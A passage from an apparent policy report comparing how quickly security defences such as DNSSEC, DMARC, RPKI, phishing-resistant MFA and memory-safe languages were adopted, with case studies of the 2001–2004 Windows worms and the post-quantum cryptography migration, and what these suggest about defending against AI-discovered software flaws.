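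A mistake in a signature can also make a domain unreachable for everyone who checks it. In March 2025, APNIC (2025) listed several internet providers that were turning off these checks. Lewis accepts the economic explanation in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024) but suspects that the design also discourages adoption. The two explanations overlap because the design determines how many companies have to pay.

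Money did help in some countries. From 2012 the Dutch registry, SIDN, gave registrars a discount for each domain signed with DNSSEC, and by February 2017 they had signed 46% of .nl domains, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC Inventory, February 2017* (2017). The discounts in the Netherlands and Sweden were only a few per cent, so they paid off only for operators with hundreds of thousands of domains, as NLnet Labs (2018) pointed out. But those operators could sign domains in bulk. Progress in the Netherlands later slowed too, and SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security* (2022) reported gains of one or two percentage points a year.

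By January 2026, only about 10% of names in the median country domain had signatures. Seven country domains had passed 50%, which ICANN (2026) attributed to deliberate policy.

### Available, switched on and enforced

An adoption figure can count people who could use a defence, people who have switched it on, or people who have set it to block attacks. These numbers can be very different for the same technology.

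Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code or a security key. Liu found that 70% of workers used some form of it in January 2025, but only 14% used a phishing-resistant form. These figures count people who signed in that way within a month. Liu's employer, Okta, produced the study from its own customers' data. Okta sells sign-in software, so its customers probably use MFA more than other companies do.

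DMARC lets the owner of a domain tell mail servers whether to deliver, treat as spam or reject messages that falsely claim to come from it. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found a DMARC record on 458,467 of the top million domains in July 2026. Only 46.9% of those domains, or about 21% of the million, told servers to reject every forged message or treat it as spam. The most common record, used word for word by 58,064 domains, requests neither action nor reports.

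Berezin works for an email marketing company. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, found in its *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) that 22.9% of 1.8 million domains asked servers to act on forged mail. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, applied a stricter standard to the top 100,000 domains. The share that rejected all forged mail and received reports about it rose from 13.1% to 14.8% between April and December 2025.

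Internet routing depends on networks announcing which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert other people's traffic. Under a system called RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of who may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record. Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, reported that the share of routes with such records had grown from a third to just over half in two years. The share was 60.3% by February 2026, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). The records help only if networks reject false routes, and Madory found that such routes reached 24% fewer monitoring points in April 2024 than at the start of 2022.

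Memory-safe programming languages prevent memory errors like the one in FFmpeg. Google (2024) reported that such errors caused 76% of vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system, in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the share below 20% in 2025. Rust, a memory-safe language, made up about 21% of new low-level code in the 2022 version of Android (Google, *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13*, 2022). By 2025 Google's developers were adding more Rust than C++, but the old C and C++ code remained.

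The table compares these histories. The fourth column shows the result of applying the adoption formula to the first and last measurements. For checked DNSSEC signatures, the first measurement comes from APNIC's *DNSSEC validation revisited* (2020) and the last from APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026).

| Defence | What the percentage counts | Change | Time from 10% to 90% at that pace | Source |
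|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Page loads in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) to 95–99% (about 2020) | 4–7 years | Thompson and colleagues |
| Phishing-resistant MFA | Okta's workforce users | 8.6% (2024) to 14.0% (2025) | 8 years | Liu |
| DMARC, published | Top 1.8 million domains | 29.1% (2023) to 52.1% (2026) | 14 years | EasyDMARC |
| RPKI records | Internet routes (IPv4) | 33% (2022) to 60.3% (2026) | 16 years | Madory; APNIC |
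| DNSSEC, checked | Users whose lookups include a check | 12% (2019) to 36% (2025) | 19 years | APNIC |
| DMARC, strictest setting with reports | Top 100,000 domains | 13.1% to 14.8% (April to December 2025) | 21 years | Länge and colleagues |
| Memory-safe languages | Memory errors among Android's flaws | 76% (2019) to under 20% (2025) | Not an adoption share | Google; Vander Stoep |

The estimates for phishing-resistant MFA and strict DMARC each cover a year or less, so they could change a good deal with more data.

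### Why some defences spread faster

DNSSEC differs from HTTPS in several ways. More parties have to act, and it does nothing if any one of them doesn't. No single company can switch it on for everyone, and the companies that pay for it gain little. Comparing the two therefore cannot show which difference matters most. Cases where one condition changed and the technology stayed the same are better evidence.

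China's adoption of RPKI is the clearest of these examples. Between April and July 2026, the share of Chinese routes with signed records rose from 4% to 81%, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The national registry had published records for the country's main internet providers, and a single record grew from 69 authorizations to 19,975. The number of networks had not fallen, but adoption was fast because one organisation could act for most of them, much as a few large companies could sign Dutch domains in bulk.

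Such concentration also has risks. In January 2024 an attacker logged in to the registry account of the Spanish provider Orange España with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its RPKI settings. Other networks then rejected many of Orange's genuine routes as invalid, which caused an outage.

Vendors can have a similar effect by changing a default or making a setting mandatory. In 2024 Okta began requiring MFA for customers' administrators, and by August 2025 all of them were using it. Microsoft (2026) announced that passkeys, a phishing-resistant replacement for passwords and text-message codes, would become the default in its business sign-in service from September 2026. From 1 February 2027, Microsoft will no longer send text-message codes itself, and anyone who still uses them for MFA will have to register a passkey before signing in.

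However, organizations may do only the minimum required. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring DMARC records from anyone sending them at least 5,000 emails a day, but they accepted records set to take no action. Berezin found that the rule had clearly increased the number of records, but that many owners did only the minimum. In the month before the July count, the share of records that enforced anything fell by 0.44 percentage points.

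The evidence that adoption depends on who benefits is less clear. The Dutch discounts suggest that even a small payment can matter, but SIDN was also promoting DNSSEC in other ways. DMARC fits the explanation, since a strict setting mainly protects the people who receive forged mail, while the domain's owner risks losing genuine messages. RPKI is a partial exception, because most routes now have a record even though publishing one only helps if other networks act on it. Nearly all of the largest carriers reject false routes, so a new record is useful at once.

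The protection a defense gives while only partly deployed has a large effect on safety, whether or not it affects the speed of adoption. APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018) notes that one missing part of the DNSSEC chain reduces the benefit of all the others. In Android, by contrast, each new component written in Rust avoids memory errors from the start. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 such flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the true figure were 50 times higher, it would be about a hundredth of the figure for C and C++.

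### AI defences that can arrive by default

AI-based defences can spread fastest when a few vendors control them. When Mozilla fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, users got the fixes through an ordinary update and did not have to adopt any AI tool. Makers of operating systems and cloud services can do the same with their own code. Email is also concentrated. By Berezin's count, Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the mail-accepting domains in the top million, so they could give all of these domains a better phishing filter without asking each owner to install one.

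For other defensive uses of AI, a vendor can supply the software, but each organisation has to do some of the work itself. An AI agent that patches a bank's payment system needs a test copy of the system and permission to change it, and one that monitors a water plant needs someone to respond to its alarms.

Adoption figures for such tools can mislead in the same way as those for DMARC. Suppose 60% of companies have an AI scanner in a security product they already pay for, half of those switch it on, and 40% of that half let it install fixes on its own. A survey could report adoption of 60%, 30% or 12%. A count of fixes, such as Anthropic's count of the flaws that business customers patched with Claude Security, does not show what share of customers used the tool or how many flaws they left open.

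### Whether AI will speed up adoption

Defensive technologies could spread faster than this history suggests if AI does the work that slowed earlier ones down. An AI agent could, for instance, configure a company's sign-in system or translate old C++ into Rust. Let's Encrypt is a good precedent, because HTTPS spread quickly once software had automated the tedious job of obtaining and renewing certificates.

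Better tools may not make a defensive technology spread quickly. DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to protect domain name records from forgery, has much better tools than it once did, but the signing of domains and the checking of signatures have continued to grow slowly, according to APNIC's article on automation. Registries in Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic already accept automatic updates of signing keys. The registry for .com, which has 42% of the world's domains, cannot do so without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. An AI agent could prepare the settings in seconds but would still have to wait for ICANN's approval.

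To set DMARC to "reject" safely, a company has to find every service that legitimately sends email in its name. An AI agent could do much of this by reading the reports that mail servers send back. But some domain owners may not be paying attention. Länge and colleagues found that 89% of the domains they followed stayed in the same DMARC category for eight months. An agent can't help owners who never ask for one, but a mail provider could reach them by running the agent for all its customers.

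Translating old code is harder to check than changing a setting, because the new program has to do everything the old one did. AI-written patches can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, and a translation changes far more code than a patch. Developers can limit the risk by starting with small components that handle data from untrusted sources. The Chromium browser project has replaced its software for reading PNG images, web fonts and JSON (a common data format) with versions written in Rust.

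Old code may also become more dangerous than Android's record suggests. Memory errors fell as a share of Android's vulnerabilities at a time when finding flaws in old code took scarce expertise. AI models have since made such flaws much easier to find, so there could be a new surge of discoveries in the remaining C and C++ code, which would make translating it more urgent.

AI-enabled attacks may also persuade more organisations to adopt defences, because managers who expect more attacks have a better reason to spend money on preventing them. Microsoft justified its move to passkeys partly by reporting that up to 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-enabled phishing campaigns, compared with about 12% in traditional ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because Microsoft sells the sign-in service and compared the highest rate for AI-enabled campaigns with a typical rate for traditional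 ones.

Suppose 10% of organisations let an AI tool install fixes today, and the practice spreads as fast as phishing-resistant sign-in. After a seven-month head start, the share would be 13%, or 17% if AI doubled the pace of adoption.

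## The internet worms of 2001–2004 and Microsoft's response

Between 2001 and 2004, a series of worms spread across the internet through flaws in Microsoft software. Microsoft had already published patches, but many computer owners had not installed them. The company then changed how it wrote and configured Windows, and large outbreaks became rare. The episode is an encouraging precedent for expecting a dangerous transition to end, although attackers also found other methods.

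### How a worm spreads

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Each copy typically sends an exploit to randomly chosen internet addresses. If a vulnerable computer receives the exploit, the worm installs itself there, and the new copy starts doing the same.

Around 2000, broadband began to keep home and office computers connected all day, often with no firewall. Windows also ran many services by default. These are programs that wait for messages from other computers, and a flaw in any of them could let a worm in. The Code Red worm, for example, attacked Microsoft's web server software. Many of the machines it infected were probably ordinary office computers, since the number infected rose sharply around 8 a.m. and fell as people went home. Moore, Shannon and Brown suspected in *Code-Red* that the users of these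 computers did not know they were running a web server.

A worm's speed depends on how many addresses each copy can try and how many computers are vulnerable. Early in its spread, each copy of the 2003 worm Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second. At least 75,000 computers were vulnerable, out of about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a copy found a new victim about every

4.3 billion / (4,000 × 75,000) ≈ 14 seconds.

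The number of infected computers should then have doubled about every 10 seconds (14 × ln 2). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds. This shorter time suggests that somewhat more than 75,000 computers were vulnerable.

### Five outbreaks

The Code Red worm sent web servers an overlong request that overwrote their memory. Microsoft had released a patch by 26 June 2001, and the worm appeared on 12 July. Because of a programming mistake, every copy tried the same list of addresses, so the worm spread slowly. On 19 July, a corrected version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Restarting a computer removed the worm but not the flaw, and many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that Code Red and its successors cost $2.6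 billion. They also found that the networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

The same researchers checked 10,000 randomly chosen infected addresses each day to see which machines had been patched. The number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage. After the worm became active again on 1 August, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%.

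**Nimda** followed on 18 September 2001. It emailed itself to people, copied itself into shared folders, infected people's computers through web pages, attacked web servers and used back doors left by the worm Code Red II. Microsoft had patched the web server flaw in October 2000 and the browser flaw in March 2001. Estimates of the number of victims are unreliable, partly because monitors that detect random probes miss infections that arrive by email.

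**Slammer** attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, about six months after Microsoft released the patch. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte message that needed no reply, whereas Code Red had to wait for each address to answer. After three minutes, its copies were making 55 million attempts a second, so every 78 seconds they made as many attempts as there are internet addresses. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it had infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Many network operators began blocking it within an hour, which relieved their networks but came too late to prevent infections. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted flights, cash machines and an emergency call centre.

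**Blaster** used a flaw in Windows' remote procedure call (RPC) service, which lets a program on one computer run a function on another. Microsoft announced the flaw and released a patch on 16 July 2003, but withheld the details. Errata Security (2013) recounts that a group of researchers figured them out within an hour and had a working exploit about three hours later. Another researcher published an exploit on 26 July, and Blaster, which appeared on 11 August, contained code copied from it.

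Network monitors counted more than 100,000 computers infected with Blaster in the first week, but Microsoft later reported that its removal tool had cleaned about 8 million computers in January 2004. Nineteen research universities spent an average of about $300,000 each recovering from Blaster and its variants. ACM Queue describes a company where a worm of this kind disabled more than 100 payment systems while technicians were still testing the company's own latest software update.

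**Sasser**, written by a German teenager, appeared on 30 April 2004, 17 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited in the Windows service that checks logins. According to Microsoft, recovery took five days, compared with 38 for Blaster, because the company had a better emergency plan (Naraine, *Sasser*, 2005).

| Worm | Time from patch to outbreak | Known infections | Time to double at first |
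|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 23 days | 359,000 on the first day | About half an hour |
| Nimda | 11 months (web server flaw) | Uncertain | Not well measured |
| Slammer | 6 months | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds |
| Blaster | 26 days | 100,000 to 8 million | 9 minutes |
| Sasser | 17 days | Uncertain | Not well measured |

Slow patching is a good explanation for the spread of Nimda and Slammer, whose victims had months to install the patch, but a weaker one for Blaster and Sasser. The hypothetical bank described earlier needs 28 days to install a patch, and both worms would have arrived before it finished. Organisations also needed protection for machines they had not yet patched.

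### Microsoft changes course

On 15 January 2002, six months after Code Red, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when faced with a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo with some mockery, because Microsoft had taken years to stop its email program from launching dangerous attachments automatically.

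Microsoft then stopped normal work on Windows. In the last week of January, about four of its security staff trained 8,500 people in ten full lecture-room sessions. From 1 February to the end of March, those 8,500 worked only on security, for a total of about 1,400 person-years. Steve Lipner, who helped run the effort, described it in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. Teams drew up threat models, which list how an attacker could reach each component and what would stop them. They reviewed the code, and an individual developer had to sign off on every file. They also switched off features that most customers did not need. Other product teams later paused for one to two months each.

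In 2004 Microsoft turned this emergency work into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes its steps. A security adviser joins each project at the start. The team models threats during design, then checks the code with fuzzers, scanners and human review while writing it. Before release, a separate team judges whether the product is ready.

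Early results were good. Microsoft reported issuing 40 critical or important security bulletins in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server, but only nine in the same period for Windows Server 2003. Lipner and Howard thought it too early for firm conclusions, and a count of bulletins leaves out flaws that nobody has found. The 2002 review, for instance, had missed the flaw that Blaster used. Windows Server 2003 still contained the flaw when it went on sale, and Microsoft had to patch it less than three months later.

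### Service Pack 2

The most effective change against worms was Service Pack 2 (SP2), a free update to Windows XP that Microsoft finished on 6 August 2004. It switched on a firewall that blocked incoming messages unless the user or an administrator allowed them. Windows XP already had a firewall, but it was off by default. A firewall does not stop an email attachment or an infected web page, so eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* was only partly right to argue that users who had switched on the earlier firewall would have been safe from worms like Nimda.

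*Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to the update (Andersen and Abella, 2004) described several more barriers. The table lists the main changes from these years and the attacks they addressed.

| Change | Attacks it stopped or slowed | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Web server off by default (Windows Server 2003) | Code Red, on machines that didn't need a web server | Attacks on web servers in use |
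| Firewall on by default (SP2) | Blaster and Sasser | Email, web pages and any service the owner had allowed |
| RPC refuses anonymous callers (SP2) | Blaster, even with the firewall off | Callers using "named pipes", which Microsoft exempted so that older software would still work |
| Limit on unfinished outgoing connections (SP2) | Slows worms like Code Red | Worms like Slammer, which need no connection |
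| Automatic updates | Worms that arrive after the update | Attacks before a patch exists or reaches the machine |

The firewall was especially useful because it stopped strangers from reaching a service, which protected people even from flaws that nobody had discovered yet. Microsoft therefore did not have to find every mistake in the service.

### How long the installed base took

Home users got SP2 quickly through automatic updates, which about 200 million customers were using by May 2005. Companies were slower because the new settings caused problems in dozens of applications. Microsoft gave them tools to block the automatic download for 240 days. *Slow Corporate Rollout for Windows XP SP2* (Bekker, 2005) reported on a survey of 251 North American companies shortly before this period ended. Only 24% of their Windows XP computers had SP2, and 40% of the companies were actively avoiding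 it.

Many companies had not yet moved to Windows XP. In mid-2005, it ran on 38% of corporate PCs and Windows 2000 ran on 48%, according to CRN's *Windows 2000 Still Dominates Enterprises* (2005). The survey found that only about 9% of corporate PCs had SP2.

The next worm, Zotob, appeared on 14 August 2005, less than five days after Microsoft's bulletin on the flaw it exploited. It spread mainly among Windows 2000 machines. *The Zotob Storm* (Schneier, 2005) reported that it severely disrupted some networks and went unnoticed on others. Computers with SP2 were largely safe, even unpatched, because attackers could not exploit the flaw on them without logging in.

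Old worms also survived on computers running earlier versions of Windows XP. In late 2005, Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting about 500 copies of Blaster a day. Of the copies it had removed, 79% were on the original version of Windows XP and 21% on Service Pack 1, with almost none on Service Pack 2. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) quotes a Microsoft manager who said people were reinstalling Windows from their original discs, which removed the patch.

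The transition therefore took three years from Code Red to SP2, and at least another year for most corporate computers. Microsoft supported Windows 2000 until 2010, so some companies had little reason to upgrade quickly.

### Did the worms stop?

In May 2005, after a year without a major worm, Marc Maiffret of eEye, the security company that had analysed Code Red, told Naraine that the lull proved nothing. He was right to be unimpressed, because there had been only about five major worms in five years. If worms arrive at random at a rate of one a year, the chance of a year without one is e^−1, or 37%.

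The later gaps are harder to attribute to chance. More than three years passed between Zotob and the next comparable Windows worm, Conficker, and another eight and a half before WannaCry. At the earlier rate, a gap as long as the first would have a probability of about 4%, and one as long as the second about one in 5,000. People disagree about which worms count as major, but chance is a poor explanation for such a large decline.

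Conficker appeared in November 2008, 29 days after Microsoft issued an emergency patch, and infected several million computers. It connected through a named pipe, which SP2 had exempted from its ban on anonymous calls. The firewall still blocked the worm unless the owner had allowed file sharing, as many offices had. Later versions also guessed weak passwords and spread on USB drives.

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. It infected more than 200,000 computers, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom, and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. Its exploit came from the NSA, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it a month earlier. Most victims ran Windows 7, which had a firewall and an available patch, but organisations often let their own computers share files, so one infected machine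 could attack the rest. Six weeks later, the NotPetya worm used the same exploit, along with stolen passwords that let it into patched machines too.

By then, Windows was much harder for a worm to attack from the open internet, but unpatched machines inside an organisation's network could still infect one another much as they had in 2003.

### Home routers and the profit motive

Home routers and internet providers, along with Microsoft's changes, helped make worms rarer. Households were buying routers to share one broadband connection. A router usually discards incoming messages that no computer on its network requested, so it works as a simple firewall. Many internet providers also blocked the network ports that Blaster had used.

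But routers should have protected old and new versions of Windows alike, and Microsoft found almost no Blaster on SP2. That comparison isn't conclusive, because people who installed SP2 may have been more careful in other ways. Zotob provides better evidence, because it could infect Windows 2000 machines but not SP2 machines in the same office, behind the same router. Routers and SP2 probably both helped, with routers more important in homes and SP2 more important on shared networks.

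Attackers' motives were changing too. Code Red defaced web pages and Blaster tried to knock out a Microsoft website, but neither made money. Criminals who steal card numbers or rent out hijacked computers want to remain unnoticed. Maiffret predicted fewer worms because, he pointed out, an outbreak makes people patch, which is bad for such criminals.

This explains where criminals went better than it explains why worms failed. Schneier's *Attack Trends* reported that Windows' RPC service, which Blaster had attacked, was still one of the two most common targets across 450 monitored networks in late 2004, although some of that traffic was probably left over from old worms. Conficker's operators also wanted money, and used the worm to sell fake antivirus software. Worms were evidently still worth building for profit if enough machines were vulnerable.

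Criminals meanwhile turned to infected emails, spyware and identity theft, and later to ransomware. In 2005 the analyst Jon Oltsik warned that fewer worms did not mean fewer malicious attacks. The worm years therefore support a narrow version of the hypothesis, in which defenders largely closed off one method of attack. They do not show that computer users as a whole became safer than they were before 2001.

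### How far the parallel with AI holds

The worms exploited flaws that Microsoft had been shipping for years, and AI models are now finding even older ones. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that dates from 1998, three years before Code Red, and lets anyone who can reach a machine over the network crash it. Mythos Preview found it during about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

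The speed of exploit writing has changed less than one might expect. The researchers in 2003 needed about four hours, and Mythos Preview's slowest Windows exploit took longer. But Blaster's author waited for someone else to publish an exploit, so companies had 26 days to patch. AI may remove that delay, and attackers can also use it to work on many more flaws at once.

Slammer spread so fast that, as Moore and colleagues noted, a similar worm could have infected 20,000 machines in under an hour. That speed made programs with few users worthwhile targets. AI may also make rare industrial equipment worth attacking by reducing the effort an attack takes.

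Microsoft could do most of the repair work in 2002 because nearly all the affected machines ran its software. It could take thousands of engineers off their regular work, change a default setting and send the update to hundreds of millions of computers. Nobody can do that for the flaws AI is finding today, which are spread across thousands of companies and volunteer projects. The comparison with 2002 is therefore closest for browsers, phones and cloud services, and weakest for factory controllers.

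Attackers' tools were also fairly stable. Slammer spread much faster than Code Red, but both tried random addresses and relied on a service that accepted messages from any computer on the internet, so the same kind of firewall could stop both. AI models, by contrast, improve every few months, so a company that has fixed every flaw one model can find may have to start again with the next. Blocking access to a service is a more lasting protection because it doesn't depend on finding each flaw first. But a capable model may look for another way in, such as a stolen password or a flaw in the firewall.

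The worms were conspicuous, and Code Red's second outbreak persuaded owners to patch when weeks of warnings had not. An intruder who uses AI to steal data quietly may not provoke the same reaction. But defenders in 2026 had warnings and access to strong models before most attackers did, while Microsoft began its overhaul only after the first large outbreaks.

Microsoft also took 31 months to get from Gates's memo to SP2, and Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all struck during that time. The same delay after the announcement of Mythos Preview would last until November 2028. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind the leading ones, attackers could by then download a model equivalent to any released up to spring 2028.

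## The planned move to post-quantum cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet connections. Governments and technology companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. They are trying to finish before a quantum attack is possible, whereas Microsoft rebuilt its defences after the first big worms had struck. The US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016, and the official timetable runs to 2035. In late 2026 AI laboratories found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, which added a second reason to hurry.

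### What a quantum computer would break

When a browser connects to a bank's server, the two first agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that an eavesdropper can read. The server also signs part of this exchange, and its certificate lets the browser check the signature. Both sides then use the key to encrypt the data they send.

The key exchange and the signature depend on public-key cryptography, in which each party publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. In the RSA method, the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes for the 617-digit numbers in common use.

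In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers. His method relies on finding the length of a repeating cycle. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49, and the numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15. For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process many powers in one operation and make the wrong cycle lengths cancel out, so that a measurement probably reveals the right one. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common kind. Existing quantum computers are much too small for either task.

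Encrypting the data itself is much less of a problem. Regenscheid (2026) explained in a NIST presentation that the agency will keep approving encryption methods with at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers. The replacements are therefore for key exchange and signatures. Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) lists the first three standards, which NIST finished in August 2024: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has found a shortcut like Shor's for these problems.

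### Mosca's inequality

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a quantum computer exists. The NSA (2026) says adversaries are already doing this, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. There is a problem if

x + y > z,

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the migration takes, and z is how long until the threat arrives.

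Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 25 years, needs six years to migrate, and expects a large quantum computer in 12. A record that the hospital sends just before it finishes migrating must stay secret until year 31 (6 + 25), but an attacker who kept a copy could read it from year 12. Even an instant migration would not protect traffic that attackers have already recorded. If the records had to stay secret for only five years, that record would need protection only until year 11, a year before the quantum computer is expected.

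For most signatures, x is close to zero, because forging yesterday's login is useless. The exception is equipment that trusts one signing key for its whole life. If a controller will accept updates signed with today's key for the next 20 years, an attacker who can forge that key's signatures in year 12 can install malicious software on the controller during the remaining eight years.

### The official timetable

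Nobody knows z, so officials have set dates to plan around. NIST published its draft plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), in November 2024, and it was still a draft in the summer of 2026. The most important change in 2026 was a June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (The White House, 2026).

| Date | Step |
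|---|---|
| 2016 | NIST invites proposals for new algorithms |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| January 2027 | New commercial equipment for US national security systems must support post-quantum algorithms |
| 2030 | Owners phase out national security systems that cannot support them |
| End of 2030 | The most important US civilian federal systems use post-quantum key exchange; NIST discourages RSA-2048 and methods of similar strength |
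| End of 2031 | The same civilian systems use post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | NIST stops approving all public-key methods that a quantum computer could break |

The order's dates apply only to systems that the government classes as high-value or high-impact, although *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order as bringing the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. The White House budget office still aims for 2035 for other systems, according to Encryption Consulting. Britain wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most important work by 1 January 2031.

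Some companies plan to move faster. Google and the network company Cloudflare are both aiming for 2029.

### Why browsers moved first

Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so its figures are a good measure of adoption on the web. It switched on post-quantum key exchange for its customers' sites in 2022. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that this key exchange was protecting most human traffic to the company's network by late October 2025. The share had passed 65% by April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). At that pace, adoption would take about three years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with four to seven years for HTTPS.

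Very few people had to do anything. Cloudflare added support for post-quantum key exchange to its servers, and heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth to updates that added it to browsers. If one side does not support the new method, the two computers use the old one, so early adopters can still connect. The usual version is a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. Connections are safe from later decryption as soon as both ends support the new method, because someone who only records traffic cannot force the computers to use the old one.

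Cloudflare's percentage counts key exchange only. Signatures are further behind, and Valsorda notes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that post-quantum certificates are much less widely available. A certificate depends on a chain of signatures leading back to a root, a key that browsers and other software trust in advance. Root operators, certificate issuers and server owners all have to change. Hurst explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that adding a new root does not make anyone safer on its own. If attackers can forge certificates under the old root, they can deceive every program that still trusts it, including those that also trust the new one. Most of the security benefit therefore comes at the end, when software makers remove the old root.

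The new signatures are also bigger. By Regenscheid's figures, a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common size of RSA. Five signatures in one connection would take about 12,100 bytes instead of 1,900.

Cloudflare therefore split the work into stages. heise online's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* gives target dates of mid-2026 for connections between Cloudflare and its customers' servers, mid-2027 for visitors' connections and early 2028 for company networks. Cloudflare also has to switch off the old methods, because an attacker who can interfere with a connection might otherwise force both sides to use them.

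Hardware takes longer still, because some devices have the algorithm that checks their updates built into a chip, and changing it means replacing the device. Nobody seems to have published a measure of post-quantum adoption in operational technology, where equipment commonly stays in use for 10 to 15 years. Some of this equipment, such as a controller that uses Modbus, has no cryptography to replace.

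Deadlines alone may not speed up the move much. Hurst points out that the US government told its agencies to sign their domain names with DNSSEC by December 2009. Almost 17 years later, NIST's public scans still find federal domains without signatures.

### Applying the inequality to flaws that AI finds

For software flaws, x mostly drops out of Mosca's inequality, because an attacker cannot record a computer today and break into it after the owner has patched it. However, a patch does not recover data already stolen, and an intruder who got in earlier may still be there, which is why CISA's strictest deadline includes a check for intruders.

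That leaves y > z, where y is the time an owner takes to fix a system and z is the time until the threat arrives. The threat has largely arrived, since attackers are already using cheap open-weight models. With z at zero, every system is exposed until its owner fixes it. A head start for defenders makes z positive again for a while, but y varies so much that the same head start can be ample for one system and almost useless for another.

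| System | Time to fix one flaw (y) | Exposure after a seven-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | Days | None |
| Typical exploited flaw in a large organisation | 43 days | None |
| Slowest 9% of cases in Qualys's data | More than a year | At least five months |
| New industrial controller that cannot accept patches | 10–15 years, until replacement | About 9–14 years |

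The table is optimistic because it treats each flaw separately and assumes defenders find it on the first day. In the earlier example, the backlog took 20 months to clear.

The post-quantum migration also has a known end, because a company can list every place where it uses RSA and know what to install in each. If it has 1,000 such places and updates 200 a year, it will finish in five years, provided the replacement stays secure. A backlog of software flaws has no known end as long as stronger AI models keep finding more.

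The threats also grow differently. A quantum computer too small to break RSA does not weaken an RSA-protected connection, so the danger should come almost all at once. With AI, each new model makes attackers somewhat more capable, which makes it harder to set a deadline for the work. But owners also see attacks along the way, which may persuade them to act, whereas someone who puts off post-quantum migration may see no harm until it is too late.

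Finally, the post-quantum transition came with much more warning. Federal agencies will have had 14 years between NIST's first call for proposals and the 2030 deadline, including six with finished standards. The Five Eyes agencies' June warning about AI put the timeline at months, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A decade of warning was enough to move most browser connections to post-quantum cryptography, but only to begin moving certificates. Owners of industrial equipment are unlikely to do better with a few months.

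### The weaknesses AI laboratories found in 2026

AI is now testing two assumptions behind the post-quantum plan: that mathematicians would not weaken the old methods much before quantum computers arrived, and that the new methods would last.

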